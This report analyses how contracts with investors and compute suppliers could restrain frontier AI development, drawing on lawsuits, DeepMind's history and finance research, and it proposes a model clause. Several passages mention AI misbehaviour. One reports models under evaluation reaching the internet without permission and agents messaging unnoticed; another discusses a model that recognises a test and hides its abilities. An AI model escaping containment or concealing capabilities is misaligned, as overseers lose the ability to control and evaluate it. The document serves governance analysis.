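Getting into court is easier than winning. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that at least some sensible people would approve. The developer's directors could say that they considered the missing test but feared losing the market to a less careful rival, and a judge would be unlikely to overrule them. The lawsuit might still be useful because it could force the company to hand over documents about the decision.

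### Musk's case against OpenAI and Microsoft

Musk's lawsuit was the most ambitious attempt by an outsider to hold a frontier developer to its promises. He had donated about $38 million to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and sued in August 2024. Because he was not a party to the investment contracts, he relied mainly on charity law. He argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source.

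As its first defence, OpenAI (2025) argued in October that Musk lacked standing to sue and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. California's attorney general had already refused to make him a "relator", a private person who sues on the state's behalf. OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) notified the court of that decision.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let him sue in his own name. According to her January 2026 order, published by FindLaw, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California until 1964. The state's Supreme Court then allowed lawsuits by people with a special interest in the trust, partly because attorneys general can't supervise every charity. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, over a donation for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The university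 had accepted the money but had not appointed anyone qualified. The judge considered Musk's position similar, even though he had given much of his money through intermediary funds that legally owned it. She applied California law, although OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because its assets and main activities are in California.

Under this reasoning, a donor who attaches conditions to a gift has more power than an ordinary member of the public. It applies only to gifts for charitable purposes, so it would not help someone who simply bought shares in Anthropic. It also covers only the conditions the donor attached, and whether Musk had attached any was a question for the trial.

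| Claim | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an implied contract | OpenAI | Musk dropped it in October 2025 |
| Interference with that contract | Microsoft | The judge rejected it in January 2026 |
| Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | The judge rejected it in January 2026 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | OpenAI | The judge let them proceed, but the jury did not decide them |
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI | Too late |
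| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting the breach of trust | Microsoft | Too late |

The claim against Microsoft matters most to other investors. On Musk's theory, an investor is liable if it knows that a developer is breaking a duty and gives it substantial help. Microsoft noted that each version of its development agreement contained OpenAI's assurance that the deal would not violate obligations to anyone else. The judge accepted this as evidence in Microsoft's favour, but found enough evidence on the other side for a trial, including a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. An investor therefore can't count on a standard assurance to protect it if its own executives have written down their doubts.

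After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). According to The American Bazaar, the harm had to have occurred after 5 August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft.

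Musk had argued that he could not have known the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, but there was strong evidence against this. Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision "substantive", while Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called the defence "technical". Molo is right that the verdict doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promises.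 But time limits serve a serious purpose. Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI by 2024, and a court can't easily undo six years of deals.

The verdict also left open what a court could have ordered. Musk sought between $79 billion and $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). The upper figure is about 3,500 times what he had donated. By the trial, he wanted the money to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and asked the court to remove Altman from the board. The judge had just begun to hear evidence on remedies when the jury returned its verdict.

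The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Fortune (2026), the judge suggested that the appeal would be hard to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings about what someone knew and when. The appeal's progress since May is unclear.

Musk was also an unusual plaintiff. He had founded a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI (2025) accused him in its counterclaims of "pretending to represent the public" while trying to damage a rival. He may have wanted both to serve the public and to hurt a competitor. Few people can pay for a case like this, and those who can are likely to have business interests of their own. The limitation period may have run out by the time such a person decides to sue. This risk is greater when contracts are secret, although for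 some claims the period starts only when the plaintiff learns, or should have learned, of the wrong.

### Google's promises to DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly agreed to the sale on the conditions that Google would not let anyone use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee the technology.

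The companies do seem to have had a written contract about the board. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that they had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, and that it gave the board control over any AGI that DeepMind created. This term went further than Microsoft's AGI clause, because it covered control of the technology itself and not just a partner's licence. Neither company has published the agreement. It is less clear whether the promise about military use was in a binding document.

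The board achieved little that anyone outside Google could see. Google never published a list of members. The board reportedly met at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015, with Musk taking part, but it does not seem to have met regularly. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

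The promise about military use did not last either. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out AI for weapons, but they were company policy, and Google removed that commitment in February 2025.

Nobody was well placed to enforce either promise. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled both sides of the agreement. DeepMind could sue its parent only if its directors chose to, and Google could replace the directors. The founders might have had personal rights if they had signed the agreement, but they now worked for Google and would have struggled to show a financial loss. Since 1999, English law has allowed outsiders to enforce a contract term if the contract says so or the term is meant to benefit them. But the parties can exclude this right, and an outsider could hardly rely on an agreement it had never seen.

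The founders' real leverage was that they and their researchers could leave. This protected the promises only while Google feared losing these people and they cared enough about the promises to leave over them. In May 2024, according to Time, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its work for military customers and to set up a new governance body to prevent military use of the technology. Google had reportedly agreed to an ethics board ten years earlier.

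## What would a contract that restrained risky development need to contain?

A contract that restrained risky development would need a trigger that outsiders can measure, a verifier that neither side controls, and a consequence that outweighs the gain from a breach. The developer would also have to disclose what it is training, and the parties would need an outsider's consent to change the terms. No known contract between a frontier developer and its investors or compute partners has all of these parts. Other industries use most of them, with mixed results.

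### Lessons from loans and insurance

Banks often limit what a borrower may do while it owes them money. *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2009) examined 3,720 credit agreements between banks and listed American companies. About 32 percent capped the borrower's spending on buildings and equipment. Companies that received a new cap invested less, and their market value later rose. A private contract can therefore slow a company's expansion, roughly as a limit on training runs would.

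A bank earns the same interest whether the borrower does well or extremely well, so it prefers caution. It also wants to enforce loan covenants because they protect its own money. AI investors, by contrast, mostly own shares and gain from fast growth.

Sustainability-linked loans and bonds serve a public aim by charging the borrower more interest if it misses a target, such as one for carbon emissions. Nobody has to sue for the increase to apply. When the Italian power company Enel missed its emissions target for 2023, the interest rate on the affected bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points. But the sums are usually small. A rise of 0.05 percentage points on a $1 billion loan costs $500,000 a year. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) compared such bonds with similar ordinary ones and found that issuers often saved more interest than they could lose by missing the target.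 The lender also earns more when the borrower misses the target, even though it is supposed to want the borrower to succeed.

Insurers have a better record in at least one case. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reduction Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of data on underground fuel tanks. One American state stopped paying for leaks from a public fund, and tank owners had to buy private insurance instead. Insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

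Insurers could price coverage for the tanks because there were thousands of them and they leaked often. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the worst accident could cost more than any insurer can pay. Federal law also required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, so this insurance market depended on a legal duty.

### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Who can check it | Main weakness |
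|---|---|---|
| Amount of computing | The compute supplier, from its own records | Says little about what the model can do |
| Test result | An evaluator with access to the model | The developer can prepare for the test |
| Incident | Whoever notices it | Some harm may already have happened |

The amount of computing used in training is the easiest thing to measure. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a developer trains on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 percent of that capacity, the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and cross the threshold after about 29 days. A supplier could calculate this without seeing the model. But as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models.

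An incident is strong evidence of danger, and a contract that defines its trigger incidents well can respond to a small one before a large one happens. According to the Not For Private Gain (2026) update on OpenAI's restructuring, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet without permission about two months before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". A contract that named unauthorised internet access as a trigger would have required a stop, but only if OpenAI had noticed the access. Staff who saw agents exchanging messages in May did not understand what this meant.

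The three triggers work best together. The amount of computing power used can determine which models need a check, test results can determine whether the developer may release them, and an incident can halt work at any time.

### The verifier

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, covering 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its own auditor. Normally each plant hired and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted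 less.

This is the best available evidence for using a verifier that neither side appoints or pays alone. The result may be weaker for AI because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, whereas a second inspector can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again.

OpenAI has started something similar on its own terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, announces on-site assessments by four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). Its protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, all of which a contract would also need to cover. The AGI panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 had no published rules on any of these. However, the assessment programme is OpenAI's own, so OpenAI can presumably end it.

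### A consequence that costs enough

As with agreed damages, the sanction has to exceed the gain from a breach by enough to offset the chance that the sanction is never imposed. Withholding $2 billion or $3 billion of investment might deter a young company, but it would not deter Anthropic, which kept about $117 billion from its share sales in 2026.

Restricting computing would be a harsher penalty. Anthropic's research computing cost about $1.6 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a breach barred it from training for two months but it still had to pay for the chips, it could lose up to $3.2 billion, less whatever it earned by using them to serve customers. The take-or-pay terms that discourage a voluntary pause would strengthen this sanction.

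Another possible consequence is a transfer of control. *Delegation Rights* models AI agents on online platforms, and under its remedy the platform regains its veto over an agent that fails the standard. The user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest in the relationship in ways no contract can specify, and they divide the gains according to what each adds. A permanent veto would discourage the user and the provider from investing, for fear that the platform would exploit it. The simulations that favour the conditional veto use illustrative values, not estimates of a real dispute.

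Under this approach, a developer's management would decide freely while its models meet the standard and lose that power when they don't. This assumes that someone can verify compliance and that a suitable party is available to take over. A platform has a natural interest in keeping its own system safe, but an investor that builds rival models has much less claim to be trusted with a veto, so someone else should hold it.

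### A model clause

In this draft, the Trustee is a nonprofit or public body with no financial stake in any AI company.

A contract could restrain risky development through a clause covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must tell an evaluator before training starts and let it test the model at any time. The developer may not release such a model, or let it act unsupervised inside the company, until the evaluator confirms that it meets a standard attached to the contract. The evaluator chooses the tests and has 60 days. If any of the developer's models enters a computer system without permission, the developer must stop the activity, tell the evaluator within 24 hours, and resume only when the evaluator agrees. A trustee appoints the evaluator and pays it from a fund that the parties fill in advance. During a breach, the investor owes no further money,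 the developer may not use the supplier's chips for training, and neither the investor nor the supplier may use those chips to train its own models. The developer must include the same clause in every contract for training capacity. The trustee may enforce the clause, and any change or waiver requires the trustee's written consent and 21 days' public notice.

The second sentence of paragraph 5 keeps a competitor from profiting when it reports a breach. The 21-day period in paragraph 7 comes from OpenAI's agreement with California, whose rule on incomplete notices is also worth copying. Under the text that the California Department of Justice signed, a notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so a developer can't start the 21-day period with a vague letter.

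Under this clause, a useful and harmless model stays off the market if the Evaluator is slow or too cautious. A fuller version would let the Trustee appoint a second evaluator after 60 days.

### Gaming the test

A developer could train a large model, use its answers to teach a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. This technique, called distillation, can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with far less computing. The clause should therefore also count the operations used to train the larger model.

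The number of attempts in a test also matters. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10 percent of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent.

The clause leaves the tests to the Evaluator because a Developer that could choose the number of attempts could pass without making the model any safer. The clause offers less protection against a model that recognises a test and hides what it can do, because nobody has a fully reliable way to detect this.

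The parties could also weaken the Standard before they attach it. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI rules, alongside its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework. The older one requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, and it covers models used inside the company. The newer one has no such requirement and largely covers models released to others. Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI, but one would expect any company to promise less when it can be fined for breaking its promises.

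### Renegotiation under pressure

Evidence from loan agreements suggests that the parties will try to change the clause. In *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 credit agreements and found that borrowers and lenders renegotiated over 90 percent of the long-term ones before maturity, rarely because of default. Most of these changes were probably sensible responses to new information.

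Under the model clause, the Investor can't sell its consent because its consent isn't enough. But the Developer can pressure the Trustee, for example by warning that a delay will bankrupt the company or that a less careful rival will develop the technology first. Either warning could be true.

A little evidence suggests that a body with a veto can use it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of a model and that its requests for information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. These are the clearest known cases of an approval right slowing releases at a frontier developer, and the right belongs to a nonprofit, not an investor. Nobody has published the length of the delays or the reasons for them. If the delays were short, they don't show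 whether the committee could block OpenAI's most important product for half a year.

### Leaving for a less strict partner

An investor that insists on the clause may lose the deal to one that doesn't. Paragraph 6 prevents a developer that has already signed from moving its training to a less strict supplier, but it can't make anyone sign. Developers are most likely to agree when they are young and need money. DeepMind's founders reportedly won their safety promises in the sale of their company, when they had something Google wanted. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had too many willing partners for any one investor to dictate terms.

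Customers might provide some of the missing pressure. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to at least two competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, and the provider is not liable. Each business's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / *n*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is how much errors cost and β is how quickly more data reduces them. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. The provider invests in safety first, then bargains with each business over the fee. The businesses can add safety training of their own before they compete for consumers.

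Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lets a business take sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety improvement costs the provider $60 million and is worth $100 million to its customers. If bargaining gives the provider half of that value, it loses $10 million on the improvement. A legal minimum raises safety in the model, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

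So customer demand gives a provider some reason to accept a safety clause, but not enough. The model also assumes that extra safety training never makes the system less useful, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't give bad legal advice, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against an attack on an unrelated hospital.

### Does OpenAI's promise to assist a rival still stand?

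Even a well-drafted clause in an investment contract leaves rivals free to race ahead, so some proposals involve agreements between developers. The oldest is a promise, which Amodei had championed, to assist a safer rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter applies it to any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

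OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough, and no rival has signed anything. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close before OpenAI does, so OpenAI does not have to act on it while it believes it is in the lead.

The promise formally survived the 2025 restructuring. Delaware made it a condition that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025). California's agreement requires the company to publish the charter and describes it in similar terms. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The statement argues that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

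In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention its charter's promise to step aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it remained committed to the promise and to explain how it would prepare to keep it. On balance, the promise remains formally in place, but OpenAI shows little sign of planning for it. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI formally dropped the charter, but they would find it much harder to prove that a particular rival had met the condition that triggers the promise.

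### The testing agreement that failed

OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a binding contract in early 2026, when they and their lawyers discussed an agreement to do more testing of each other's models. They had already evaluated each other's public models in the summer of 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* broke the story of the 2026 talks. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would get access to the other's commercially available models through the standard API, but not to unreleased ones, and neither would keep the other's data.

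The companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Ehsan suggests that they may have feared exposing trade secrets or letting a competitor distil their models. These explanations fit the reported terms poorly, because any paying customer can already query a released model. Ehsan more convincingly points to liability, since a written warning from a rival would be damaging evidence if the developer kept selling the model and someone was hurt. Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said "the liability in that case would be enormous".

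The agreement would have done little to restrain development even if the companies had signed it. It excluded unreleased models, for which a warning is most useful, and the reported terms did not require either company to act on the other's findings.

Experts already had doubts in 2023 about rival developers inspecting each other. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 safety practices from −2 to 2. Third-party audits scored 1.8, with 98 percent in favour. Scrutiny between developers scored 0.7, which was still positive but among the lowest results. The gap is large, though the sample was small and not random.

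### The competition-law problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. Testing a rival's product doesn't limit output, but agreeing to delay new models might.

A safety motive is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors restrict competition on the ground that competition itself is harmful.

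On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) explains that the complaint relies on public statements, not leaked documents, and alleges an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI then confirmed that it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,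 Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported.

The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask whether a safety agreement is legal. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, and public remarks about working together on safety are weak evidence of such an agreement.

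The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would also protect the leading companies' position and save them money.

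AI companies may not need a broad antitrust exemption to work together on safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about the same issue. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. But a favourable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. A 1984 law on joint research, which Congress later extended to standard-setting bodies, offers some protection from triple damages.

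The model clause is legally safer because an investor or supplier and a developer do not agree to it as competitors, and courts weigh the benefits of such contracts against their harms. It would be riskier if one supplier discussed the clause with every developer and then required it of all of them, because a court could see the supplier as the go-between in an agreement among rivals. An independent Trustee who sets the Standard without asking developers about their release schedules would reduce this risk.

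### Why not leave it to the law?

Sceptics argue that only a law can bind everyone. The developers most likely to sign a safety clause would have been careful anyway, and each signature gives a small advantage to a company that refuses. The leading developers appear to share this concern. Palazzolo and Efrati's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* reports that the two companies lobbied together to make sure government rules also covered competitors such as Meta and SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would achieve little if one capable developer ignored it. Microsoft, which has more experience of investing in a frontier developer than almost anyone, has called for mandatory testing and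 wants governments to have legal authority to restrict access to computing if necessary.

The sceptics are right about coverage. The case for contracts is that two companies can sign one within weeks, while a law may take years, and that lawmakers can copy terms that have worked. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple sequence: companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and legislators turn the standards into law. Microsoft wants governments to build on industry's existing practices but keep the final say.

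Steam boilers followed roughly this path. In the 1860s, an insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, began inspecting the boilers it insured, and its engineers learned what made them explode. Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules into law in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. Several years later, American engineers published a national code that many states adopted. Private inspection began about forty years before regulation, but it did not cover uninsured boilers, and legislators acted only after a disaster.

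SB 53 offers a quicker way to combine the two, because it penalises developers that break their own published safety frameworks. But OpenAI's weaker framework shows the risk of letting companies write the terms. A legislature could instead require every frontier developer to have a clause like the one above, with a minimum Standard and a Trustee that the state approves. Developers could then no longer avoid the clause by choosing a different investor.
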